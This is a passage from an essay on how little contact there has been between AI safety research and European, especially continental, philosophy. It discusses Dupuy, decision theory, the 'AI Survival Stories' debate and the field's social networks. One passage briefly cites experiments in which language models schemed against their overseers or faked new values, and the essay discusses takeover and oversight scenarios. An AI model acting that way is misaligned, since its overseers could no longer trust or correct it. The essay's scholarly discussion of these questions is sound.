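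A weaker version of the argument still works if Peter sometimes misjudges Mary. Suppose he judges her character correctly with probability *p* and trusts her only if he thinks she will cooperate. Mary can then expect 1 × *p* if she is disposed to cooperate and 2 × (1 − *p*) if she is disposed to betray, so the cooperative disposition is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. But this calculation compares dispositions she might have before the game begins. Once Mary sees that Peter has trusted her, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether he did, and even an evidential decision theorist would advise her to take the 2.

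The game also helps explain enlightened doomsaying. Betrayal is like the catastrophe, because if Peter foresees a betrayal, he acts in a way that prevents it. The players can rule out betrayal, but Dupuy can't rule out the catastrophe, because people have to fear it for the prevention to work. He therefore leaves it in the future with the small probability ε.

### The same problem among alignment researchers

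Alignment researchers have worked on Newcomb's problem since the early days of LessWrong because it bears on the design of AI systems. If a system's code can be copied or inspected, other agents may be able to predict it almost perfectly. Yudkowsky proposed a "timeless" decision theory around 2010, and he and Nate Soares later developed its successor, functional decision theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory picks whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that any accurate predictor has modelled the same procedure, so it takes one box.

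One of their standard test cases closely resembles the trust game. A man is stranded in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if she sees that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he will be safe, so paying would only cost him money. Causal and evidential decision theorists both advise him not to pay, but if he intends to follow that advice, the driver sees it in his face and leaves him behind. An agent that follows functional decision theory would pay, so it gets the ride. Mary's cooperation with Peter has the same structure, so here Dupuy is nearer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to the evidential theorists he defended in 1994.

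Fourny and colleagues describe an equilibrium among players who all reason alike and predict perfectly, whereas functional decision theory guides a single agent facing fallible predictors and opponents of any kind. Fourny and colleagues also treat the link between choice and prediction as a statistical dependence with no direction in time, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it exists because the predictor and the agent are in effect computing the same thing.

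This matters in a case suggested by the statistician R. A. Fisher, where a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Dupuy's 1994 defence of evidential choice would imply not smoking, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. Yudkowsky and Soares would let people smoke, since a gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning.

Dupuy published his first papers on these questions before LessWrong existed, so he can't have taken the idea from its members. They could easily have reached it without him, because he and they both began from Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky has said that he usually worked out his positions first and looked for precedents afterwards. Fourny and colleagues compare their equilibrium with Newcomb's problem, with several standard ideas in game theory, and with superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's proposal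 that identical reasoners should expect to make the same choice. The similarity between the two sets of ideas is not evidence that either group has read the other. The relevant papers are few enough that a reader could check in an afternoon whether either group cites the other, and a citation in either direction would count as ordinary academic contact.

### Stanford and the French department

Dupuy's career is a useful test because distance, language and a dislike of formal methods should not have kept him away from AI safety. In *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, a Stanford University profile in his own words, he reports that at the time of writing he had taught there for one quarter of each year for 38 years, while keeping his main base in Paris. Stanford is about an hour's drive from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He writes in English as well as French, uses theorems, and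 has thought about human extinction for more than twenty years.

Working at Stanford didn't necessarily bring Dupuy into contact with computer scientists, because he is a professor of French with a courtesy appointment in political science. Stanford's staff directory lists his recent courses on catastrophe and apocalyptic thinking under comparative literature, French, political science and, in one case, science and technology studies. A computer science student could have taken one, but would have had to look outside their own department. Dupuy did have opportunities for contact through his affiliation with the Symbolic Systems Program, which combines computer science with philosophy and linguistics, and as a researcher at the university's Center for the Study of Language and Information. He has also written a history of cybernetics that traces how its founders prepared the way for AI.

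If AI safety researchers have mostly overlooked Dupuy, the likely reasons are whom he met, what his department was called and whom he cited. If many of them know his work, his case suggests that living nearby can overcome a difference of tradition. Attendance records from his courses and seminars, and the references in the decision theory papers, would help to decide between these possibilities. Metzinger, by contrast, worked some nine thousand kilometres from Berkeley, yet someone in the AI risk community, at a charity his foundation supported, wrote a careful reply to his arguments.

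### How much two cases can bear

A defender of the divide explanation can use this comparison as evidence for it. Metzinger is analytic, and people concerned with AI risk answered him. If Dupuy is continental and they didn't answer him, this is the difference the explanation predicts.

The reply depends on whether one classifies Dupuy as continental or analytic, and there are good arguments for both. He takes his central problem from Jonas. He retells a parable by Günther Anders, a German critic of the atomic age, in which Noah dresses in mourning for the victims of a flood that hasn't happened yet. He has written since the 1970s about René Girard, a French theorist of violence and the sacred. These influences place him in the continental tradition. But in an essay on nuclear deterrence, which the journal Inference adapted from his French, he relies just as heavily on the American philosophers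 David Lewis and Alvin Plantinga. He uses a standard system of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and borrows Plantinga's idea that a free agent has "counterfactual power over the past". In the 2005 paper he uses an example by Bernard Williams to explain moral luck, the way an unforeseeable outcome affects how we judge a decision.

d'Agostini's rule, that two matching features such as canon and style are enough to classify someone, gives no clear answer here. Dupuy's canon is mixed. His style is essayistic when he writes alone and mathematical when he writes with Fourny and Reiche, who may be responsible for much of the mathematics. It would be easy to call him continental because he has had less to do with AI safety than Metzinger, but the explanation would then be circular.

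Either classification creates some difficulty for the divide explanation. If Dupuy is continental, then a continental philosopher has published theorems in a style that continental philosophers supposedly don't use. If he is analytic, the split can't account for any lack of contact with him. The difficulty is minor, though, because the explanation is about what usually happens and allows for exceptions. Both men are also unusual, since few philosophers of any tradition have sat on a European Commission expert group or taught for decades on two continents, and people with such careers are more likely to be exceptions than typical cases.

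Metzinger's case is also ambiguous. If tradition were the barrier and location weren't, we would expect an analytic philosopher in Germany to have contact with AI safety, as he does. He is mainly a counterexample to the claim that philosophy in Europe is continental. His tie to effective altruism separates him from the many other analytic philosophers in Germany, and the replies he received came largely through that movement. Acquaintance would explain his contact with AI safety at least as well as method does. But he may have joined the movement because he already cared about suffering and thought in the movement's terms, in which case his way of doing philosophy came before the acquaintances.

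The two men also write about different things. Metzinger has argued about artificial minds for years, while the disasters Dupuy names in his Stanford profile are nuclear war, climate change, energy, biodiversity, finance, synthetic biology and genome editing, but not AI. A safety researcher looking for philosophers on superintelligence would find Metzinger long before Dupuy, whatever she thought of either tradition.

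## Analytic philosophers in Europe and continental readers of existential risk

The divide explanation is easiest to test on analytic philosophers who work in continental Europe and on writers shaped by continental thought who took up existential risk anyway. Europe's philosophers of AI and technology fall roughly into participants, who argue about whether AI could destroy humanity and what might prevent it; critics, who reject that question or the way AI safety authors put it; and absentees, who write about the ethics of AI but leave out extinction. Analytic participants support the divide explanation, because they have the contact it predicts. Analytic absentees count against it, because they share a tradition with Nick Bostrom but do not take up his question. Critics have to be judged individually, because an objection that AI safety authors answer is also a form of contact.

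### The Dutch technical universities

Delft, Eindhoven and Twente employ one of the largest groups of philosophers of technology in Europe. Much of their work follows a method that Dutch philosophers adopted around 2000 and called the empirical turn. Earlier writers such as Heidegger, Jonas and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul had treated technology as a single force that shapes all of modern life. Hans Achterhuis at Twente, and Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers at Delft and Eindhoven, urged their colleagues to study particular technologies instead, including how engineers design them and how people use them.

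Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, both at Delft, asked in 2018 what it takes for people to have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon or a self-driving car. They argued that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it, and that somebody in the chain of design and use must understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. At Eindhoven, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids asked in 2016 how engineers should program self-driving cars to crash. They thought the trolley problem a poor guide, partly because engineers decide in advance and under uncertainty, while the person at the trolley's switch knows exactly who will die. Peter-Paul Verbeek, then at Twente, studied how ultrasound scans turn a fetus into a patient and its parents into decision-makers.

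The Delft conditions are close to alignment, since a system that tracks its makers' reasons is much of what alignment researchers want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from an analytic theory of free will and moral responsibility, and they wrote in English. But they were thinking of weapons and cars that already existed or soon would, and their account does not depend on a machine that can outwit the people in charge of it. If the analytic–continental split explained the lack of contact, a group like this should have a good deal of contact with AI safety, but it has had little on this subject.

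The empirical turn is a better explanation. A philosopher who studies a technology through its designers and users has nothing to study when nobody has built the machine. This would keep Dutch philosophers of either tradition away from superintelligence. The Dutch field contains both traditions. Verbeek builds on postphenomenology, which applies ideas from Husserl and Merleau-Ponty to the use of instruments. A journal hosted by TU Delft has topical collections on postphenomenology and AI, explainable AI, and ethics in design, and none of their titles mentions extinction. Vincent Blok, who wrote a book on Heidegger and the writer Ernst Jünger, was scientific director of the universities' joint ethics centre before he took up a chair in the philosophy of data science and AI in Rotterdam (Erasmus University, *Erasmus School of Philosophy appoints Vincent Blok to new chair*).

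These examples are not a full count, and somebody at Delft or Eindhoven has surely written about extinction. The methodological reason for Dutch philosophers to leave the subject alone is also getting weaker. Engineers now test working language models for deception and attempts to escape oversight, so a strict follower of the empirical turn could study loss of control much as Verbeek studied ultrasound, and method will no longer explain why Dutch philosophers avoid the subject if they continue to do so.

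### Müller, Nyholm and Friederich

Vincent Müller, who left Eindhoven for a professorship at Erlangen, knows the AI safety field from inside. He and Bostrom polled several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the respondents put the chance that machine superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Müller later became one of the field's more careful critics. With Michael Cannon, in the journal *Ratio* in 2022, he reconstructed the standard case for existential risk from AI as an argument with two premises:

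1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any final goal.

Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. The first requires human-like general intelligence at a higher level. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent can also think about its ends, and may give up a foolish one. So no single meaning of the word makes both premises true, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

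The obvious defence is that a machine can think about a goal without having a reason to drop it. A machine that wants only to make paperclips could understand every argument in moral philosophy and find none of them relevant to making them. Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a paper replying to Müller and Cannon. A safety author therefore answered an analytic critic based in Europe, as the analytic–continental explanation predicts, although Häggström also works in Europe and Müller had already collaborated with Bostrom.

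Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that sceptics make their case in newspapers, blogs and interviews and seldom in journals, and they name Müller and Cannon's article as an exception.

Nyholm, now at Munich, questioned a different assumption. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell write as though more control over AI were always better. In an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Nyholm pointed out that we don't think this about control in general, since we consider self-control a virtue but complete control over another person wrong. He argued that the more closely a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want total control over it, at least because of what the wish symbolises. He engages with safety authors and criticises their vocabulary, but puts aside the field's main question of whether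 AI might kill us. It is unclear whether alignment researchers took any notice.

Simon Friederich, a philosopher at Groningen who also works on physics, takes the question of extinction seriously but rejects alignment as the answer. In an article whose title recommends "symbiosis, not alignment", also in *AI and Ethics*, he argued that an AI that always does what its operators want would itself be a catastrophic risk, because it would give them enormous power that somebody would eventually abuse. He suggested that liberal democracies should let general AI develop over many generations, in a partnership with people that no single operator controls. He and Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Bochum, have since argued against the idea that alignment is a well-defined technical problem waiting for a solution. Both take part in the field's debates but disagree with much of the field about its central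 aim.

### The exchange on "AI Survival Stories"

Müller and Guido Löhr, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, founded a journal called *Philosophy of AI*, which the university library in Cologne hosts. In his editorial for the first volume, Löhr welcomes work "with an analytic orientation broadly construed". According to the journal's *About the Journal* page, the two founded it partly because no journal dealt only with AI in the analytic tradition. The volume opens with a paper on human extinction and four commentaries. The first debate in a European analytic journal was therefore on AI safety's main question, which is about as favourable a case for the divide explanation as one could expect.

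Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might survive, and find four ways for one of the premises to fail:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
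- **Alignment:** the systems' goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They use "destroying humanity" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world governed by AI if people still run their own lives. They consider a period of a few thousand years.

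Each survival story is a layer of protection, and humanity is lost only if every layer fails. So the probability of doom is a product:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

Someone who gave each survival story a 50% chance of holding, even if the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance that all four fail at one in sixteen, or about 6%. Someone who gave each story a 90% chance would put it at one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think that much confidence is unreasonable because every story faces its own difficulty. A ban, for example, needs the agreement of countries that would each gain by cheating. Sceptics who use the method must also say how they expect humanity to survive, whereas they usually criticise other people's stories of destruction.

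In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc replied that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often quarrel, but nobody infers from this alone that they will exterminate one another. He accepted that many kinds of agent would find power useful but denied that this shows how much power they would seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should want ever more. Svarc argued that to threaten the alignment story, one would have to show that seeking power, even if it meant destroying humanity, is the best way to achieve a wide range of goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne responded that states deter one another only because their strength is roughly comparable, which would not hold between people and a far more powerful AI. They also cited experiments in which advanced language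 models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have taken on new values.

The most useful exchange was with Dung. In an earlier article in *AI & Society* he had argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and Cappelen and colleagues had called that paper excellent and built on it. His commentary pointed out that their calculation can miss ways of surviving. For example, there could be many superhuman systems, most of them unaligned, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Humanity would then survive even though no plateau had occurred and people weren't overseeing anything. Widening the definition of oversight to cover this case wouldn't help, because a scenario affects the estimate only if somebody thought about it when choosing the number.

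A list of survival stories therefore tends to make doom look too likely, so Dung proposed using it as an upper bound. He proposed using a list of destruction stories, such as the one in his own earlier paper, as a lower bound, because it tends to make doom look too unlikely. If the lower bound came out above the upper, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong. This works only if the probabilities on each list are sound, since overconfidence in a listed survival story could make the upper bound too low.

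Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add a fifth survival story and accepted in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubted that it was much too high. They argued that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, it would be odd for him to stay away for some other reason. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know why people miss parties from having seen it happen many times, but nobody has yet seen whether a species survives machines more capable than itself.

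They also offered a simple model of a world with many such systems. Let *p* be the chance that any one system is aligned. With a single dominant system, humanity survives with probability *p*. With many systems, a share *p* will be aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, humanity's allies end up with about that share of the world's resources. A cautious person would prefer the certain share to the gamble. But the systems might fight, a few unaligned ones might be enough to destroy us, or the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment reduces their capability. Cappelen and colleagues left open whether many systems would be safer than one.

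Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, objected that if the danger builds up gradually, no single year of development looks alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues answered that each year's work also makes the next year's harder to stop, and that a sensible precautionary rule would take this into account. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that rapid automation might cause enough unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues found few precedents for that, the best being a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Outside the journal, Grossi (2025) argued in *What are the odds?* that someone with no idea which stories will hold should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of the way the layers depend on one another. He also separated risk from uncertainty, a distinction that Dupuy's case against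 subjective probability relies on.

Dung and Sterri are based on the European mainland, Sterri in Oslo, but the paper they were answering came from elsewhere. Cappelen and Goldstein are in Hong Kong, Hawthorne is in California, and Svarc is at Arb Research, a consultancy. The journal's editors in Amsterdam and Erlangen were willing to host the extinction debate, but that tells us less about how many other philosophers in the region wanted to join it. The people who answered Dung were professional philosophers. Goldstein had been a fellow at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which links him to the field, but nothing in the exchange shows that alignment researchers read it. The philosophers cite the laboratories' experiments, but we would need a citation count to find out whether anyone at the laboratories cites their work.

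### Critics at Karlsruhe

Researchers in technology assessment advise parliaments and the public on the likely effects of new technologies. Three researchers connected with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, one of the German centres for this work, read the academic literature on AI and extinction as outsiders. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and off-topic items, and at least two of them read each of the remaining 81 papers.

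Bareis and colleagues find that many of the papers define AI by comparison with human beings, and that a considerable proportion bring in consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire them. The papers are full of predictions and probabilities, but almost none mentions the chips, data centres, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than as prospects that policymakers should put first.

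Bareis and colleagues found the debate dominated by computer scientists and "some analytical philosophers", with few contributions from the humanities and social sciences. They interpret stories about the future, asking what such stories assume and whom they serve. They distrust Cappelen and Dung's shared habit of putting numbers on speculation, because they think numbers make it look objective and turn authors into experts. This fits the divide explanation well, since a difference of method does seem to keep the two groups apart.

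The review includes only English-language papers from indexed journals, so it misses the forums, preprints and conference papers where most AI safety work appears, including a good deal on chips and computing power. It acknowledges that critics also seem to publish elsewhere. Its objection about consciousness doesn't affect the basic argument, which assumes machines with goals and great ability, whether or not they feel anything. Showing that a forecast is speculative also doesn't show that it is unlikely, and Cappelen and colleagues would say that the sceptic's confidence in survival is speculative too.

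Bareis and colleagues also worry that attention to extinction takes resources from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers in Belgium, had already reconstructed such an argument in numbered premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and directs lawmakers towards future systems, and so distracts from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues replied that no one has shown that the talk caused the investment, since the success of ChatGPT would explain both, and that more money could pay for work on present and future harms alike. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask about this sort of interest. The question is fair here, but it doesn't settle whether the reply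 is right.

Reinhard Heil, the third of the Karlsruhe reviewers, had already interviewed a member of the international AI safety community in 2024. This was Karl von Wendt, a German novelist with a doctorate on AI, who complained that hardly anyone in Germany took the subject seriously. Heil objected that German institutions had studied AI risks at length, but agreed that uncontrollable AI got less attention than other risks. When Heil asked whether all this was science fiction, von Wendt answered with an example from economics, that of hiring someone to build a house. The builder may misunderstand the instructions, may want to do as little as possible for the money, and may leave faults that show up only years later. Von Wendt thought all three problems were worse with a machine. The conversation was friendly and substantial, and it didn't depend on a shared philosophical tradition.

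The table sorts the main European cases.

| Who | Where | Group | Contact with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch technical universities | Delft, Eindhoven, Twente | Mostly absentees | Little |
| Nyholm | Munich | Critic, silent on extinction | Discusses Bostrom and Russell |
| Müller | Erlangen | Critic | Survey with Bostrom; reply from Häggström |
| Friederich | Groningen | Participant | Argues with the field's aim |
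| Dung | Bochum | Participant | Reply from Cappelen and colleagues |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Mostly Leuven and Brussels | Participants | Co-author at the Future of Life Institute |
| Bareis and colleagues | Karlsruhe, Fribourg | Critics | Interview with von Wendt |

The rows for Müller, Friederich, Dung and the Leuven group support the analytic–continental explanation, as does Metzinger's case. The Dutch row counts against it and covers whole departments, while the supporting rows mostly cover individuals. The Karlsruhe researchers are neither analytic nor, in the usual sense, continental philosophers, so they test the explanation only indirectly.

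### From the Husserl Archives to the Future of Life Institute

Lode Lauwaert, one of the Leuven authors, has moved from continental to analytic philosophy. He began a doctoral project in 2008 on French philosophers' readings of the Marquis de Sade, and later published on Roland Barthes and Gilles Deleuze. According to his entry on a Flemish research portal, *Lode Lauwaert*, he belonged to Leuven's Husserl Archives, a centre for phenomenology and continental philosophy, from 2009 to 2018, and joined the university's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science in 2022. He now holds the university's chair in ethics and AI. IFOTES's *Lode Lauwaert*, a speaker's biography for a congress of emotional-support helplines, lists recent papers on existential risk and a forthcoming book, *The AI Endgame*.

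The field was willing to work with him. The chair and the Future of Life Institute organised a conference in Leuven in June 2026, their second on large-scale risks from AI. Rebera (2025) announced it to philosophers, engineers and lawyers in *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*.

Lauwaert's training evidently didn't determine his later interests, but he entered the debate in the analytic manner, by co-writing a paper that sets out premises and conclusions. His case would fit a modest version of the divide explanation, in which what matters is how a philosopher writes rather than what he read as a student. It is unclear what led him to change, and he may have become interested in AI before he had analytic colleagues.

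### Hecker at Cambridge

Kim Caspar Hecker applied Heidegger's ideas to existential risk without changing method. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker 2018), a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, reads the field through Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, the critic of the atomic age whose parable of Noah Dupuy retells. Heidegger thought modern technology is as much a way of seeing as a set of tools. It makes everything appear as stock to be ordered and used, so a river appears as a supply of power. Anders wrote about "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being born and imperfect when they compare themselves with the things they manufacture.

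Hecker argues that scholars of existential risk turn the future of humanity into a technological optimisation problem, and treat what technology makes possible as the measure of what we should hope for. If so, they share the attitude that Heidegger thought was the real danger, seeing the world as a stock of resources, even while they try to save us from particular machines. Someone in the field could reply that this changes the subject, since a person can want to prevent an engineered plague without seeing the world that way, and a Heideggerian who dislikes optimisation would presumably want the plague prevented too. But this doesn't answer Hecker's further point that the field already relies on views about what human beings are and what makes their future valuable, and seldom examines them.

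Analytic philosophers raise that point as well as Heideggerians. Andrea Sauchelli, writing in an analytic journal in the same volume as "AI Survival Stories", asked what we take ourselves to be when we speak of human survival, and whether future AI systems might count as part of "us" or as our rightful successors.

Hecker also found the field "curiously isolated" within academia. It borrowed methods from many disciplines, but scholars outside it hardly discussed its results. In political science, Hecker found only two passing references, both by specialists in international relations. Researchers in the field seemed to think they were nearly alone with their worries, and Hecker quotes Bostrom, who in 2009 counted three serious books and one major paper on the subject. If the field was still this isolated in 2018, continental philosophers were only one of many groups it had little contact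 with.

Hecker's admission did not depend on anyone in AI safety, although Cambridge had its own centre for existential risk. Hecker wrote the dissertation in the department of politics under the political theorist David Runciman, with funding from a German political foundation, the German research ministry and a British research council. Doctoral dissertations rarely draw published replies in any field, so a lack of replies to this one would mean little.

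### Moynihan and Worley

Thomas Moynihan has engaged with existential risk much more closely. His book *X-Risk* (2020) is a history of the idea that humanity could die out. Urbanomic, a small British press known for continental and speculative philosophy, published it, as well as his earlier book about the human spine. Moynihan distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. In religious tradition, the apocalypse gives history its meaning because the end of the world is also its judgement. But extinction would end the only beings we know of who can find meaning in anything. He argues that people couldn't worry about extinction while they believed that nature was full of minds and would replace whatever it lost. They had to learn that value might depend on them, and he gives Kant and the Enlightenment much of the credit.

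People in the field welcomed the book's subject. Moynihan has had research affiliations with Bostrom's institute at Oxford and with the existential-risk centre at Cambridge, and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers charity, interviewed him at length for its podcast. He had given the field a respectable intellectual history, and he agreed with its members that human extinction would be an immense loss. Schuster and Woods, who also set existential risk against the history of philosophy, concluded that the field had misunderstood its own central word. If Moynihan had drawn a similar conclusion, the field might have been less welcoming, so we can't tell from his case whether his sources or his conclusions mattered more.

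Gordon Worley, a software engineer and longstanding member of LessWrong, founded a small venture he called the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute. He has traced his philosophical lineage to Kierkegaard, Hegel, Schopenhauer, Husserl and Sartre, and contrasted it with the one that runs through Hume, Russell and Wittgenstein. In a long post he restated the alignment problem in stages. He began with the decision theorist's picture of an agent maximising a utility function, dropped assumptions that a real AI might not satisfy, and ended with Husserl's account of thoughts as always directed at some object. On this approach, a researcher shouldn't assume that a machine has tidy preferences, and has to ask what the machine is thinking about when it values something.

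Worley's best-known paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2020, compares expected losses in a way familiar to decision theorists. He argues that a failed attempt at alignment could be fatal, while ignoring a method that would have worked only causes delay. He concludes that researchers should reject some good methods rather than trust a bad one, and should make as few doubtful assumptions about ethics and minds as they can.

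Other forum members did respond to Worley. One asked whether phenomenology was meant to show which machines are conscious or to predict how AI would behave. Worley said both. The other member thought the first use very important, was sceptical about the second, and asked for the best thing to read. The exchange was brief but polite, and it dealt with the merits of the idea. Worley had also told him not to focus too much on the word "phenomenological", which he had chosen partly because it sounded better than "philosophical" or "continental".

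People in the field listened to Moynihan and Worley, who both accepted its central concern, and Worley had belonged to the field before he became a phenomenologist of AI. Müller rejected the standard argument and got a reply. If this pattern held over many more cases, it would be good evidence for a version of the divide explanation in which the field welcomes continental allies but replies only to analytic critics. The evidence so far is too weak to support that, because Müller had worked with Bostrom before he criticised him. It would be better to compare continental and analytic critics whom nobody in the field had met.

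## Social networks in the Bay Area, Oxford and London

Several of the philosophers in Europe who have received replies from people in AI safety already had ties to someone in the field. Müller had run a survey with Bostrom, and Metzinger's foundation supported the charity whose researcher replied to him. The network explanation treats such ties as the main cause of contact. It holds that people enter AI safety through friends, online forums, shared offices and training programmes, so the field overlooks anyone outside those circles, whether their work is analytic or continental. On this account, the isolation could arise even if nobody in the field disliked continental philosophy or had heard of it.

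### From a forum to a job

Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the people working on AI safety, described the usual way into the field in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. A student of computer science or mathematics finds blogs about AI risk, then reads a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and works by two other Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The student joins a campus group with the same interests and learns through it of boot camps, fellowships and the donors behind them. A fellowship can lead to a job on an AI company's alignment team.

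The best-known fellowship, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs people early in their careers with established researchers. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, an online publication about AI, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Fellows leave with a mentor who can recommend them and friends at the same career stage, which may matter as much as what they have learned.

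Personal connections matter in hiring because vetting strangers takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to message somebody he knew. An unknown applicant was "literally a random person from the internet", whom he would have to vet from scratch. He had no objection to strangers, but a small team with a week to read fifty applications will tend to pick people it has met.

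The forums have their own checks. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong posts on AI risk, explains that the forum's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears. Members then vote on each post, and the votes of people with a good record count for more. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits only people who have gained "significant trust" from existing members. Its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. One way to earn the trust is to post good alignment work on LessWrong, so a philosopher with ten articles in respected journals would start as a newcomer.

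Much of the field's work also appears where academics don't look for it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish at machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 he listed their usual answers on LessWrong. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. The most revealing answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

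Some AI safety researchers also avoid formal publication because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that somebody who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend time writing. Researchers who think this way post their findings on a forum or preprint server, where colleagues reply within days.

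Krueger has urged the field to make its work legible to academics. *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, makes the same case. One commenter objected that academics read blog posts too, and recommended writing technical posts for people who know the jargon and accessible ones for everyone else. That may work for machine-learning researchers, but philosophers cite what they find in journals and books, where neither kind of post would appear.

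A philosopher in Bologna who became curious about AI risk would face several small obstacles. She wouldn't see the work in her journals, she would have to learn the vocabulary from a forum, and whoever read her application wouldn't know her. These obstacles don't depend on her philosophical tradition, since an analytic philosopher in Bologna who specialized in Kripke would face them too.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

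Ahmed and four colleagues examined these networks in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to trust. The team's research began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding a good deal of AI safety work through his FTX Future Fund. They looked at whom the fund supported and also studied 80,000 Hours, whose careers website lists vacancies by cause. Ahmed interviewed people in the field, and the team ran a companion study of alignment researchers' daily work.

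Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre, lists four sites that its researchers analysed. The first is career advice and web forums, which bring people in. The second is forecasting, in which people put dates and probabilities on advances in AI. The third is AI safety research, which often circulates on the forums without peer review. Ahmed told Overthink that members build on one another's posts very quickly. The fourth is prize competitions, which offer money for work on questions that the organisers choose.

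Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, had merged into one, whose recruitment and knowledge production support each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, highlights the study's findings on close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It also repeats the study's warning that such a community may come to think alike.

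Ahmed and her colleagues found that recruits to AI safety came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She thinks the field is less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggests, and accuses its members of picking what suits them from philosophy and geopolitics. If most recruits have never studied philosophy, it is not surprising that they don't discuss Husserl.

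She also told Justin Hendrix of the website Tech Policy Press that for years she has met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who say they don't agree with all the ideas but like the community. The remark comes from a discussion among several critics of the field (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). It is good evidence for the network explanation, because people who join for the community don't need to share the philosophy.

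The study began with the recipients of one fund's grants, so it would naturally find people who know one another and miss anyone working on the same questions without a grant or a circle of friends. It had no comparison group, and most academic specialities also have jargon and close networks. Ahmed is a critic of the field who thinks its attention to speculative dangers takes time away from problems that policymakers could solve now.

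The article's review process is also a reason for some caution. It appeared in a special issue whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to place elsewhere. They therefore had the contributors review one another's work. The process was open and its purpose was reasonable, but critics of AI safety's insularity were also relying on reviewers from their own circle. The study is more convincing in its description of how people enter the field than in its judgment of what they believe.

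### Insularity according to Transformer

An article in Transformer, a publication with ties to the AI safety field, describes much the same thing. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also the field's largest donor, as the article discloses. This gives the publication a reason to be gentle with the field, so its complaints deserve some weight, but its reassurances deserve less. For example, the article reports that people generally seem to handle their conflicts of interest in good faith, but its sources for this include people who work in the field.

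Researchers, donors and company staff live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, mainly London and the Bay Area. According to the article, you probably couldn't find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests what new AI systems can do, came from such companies, and METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

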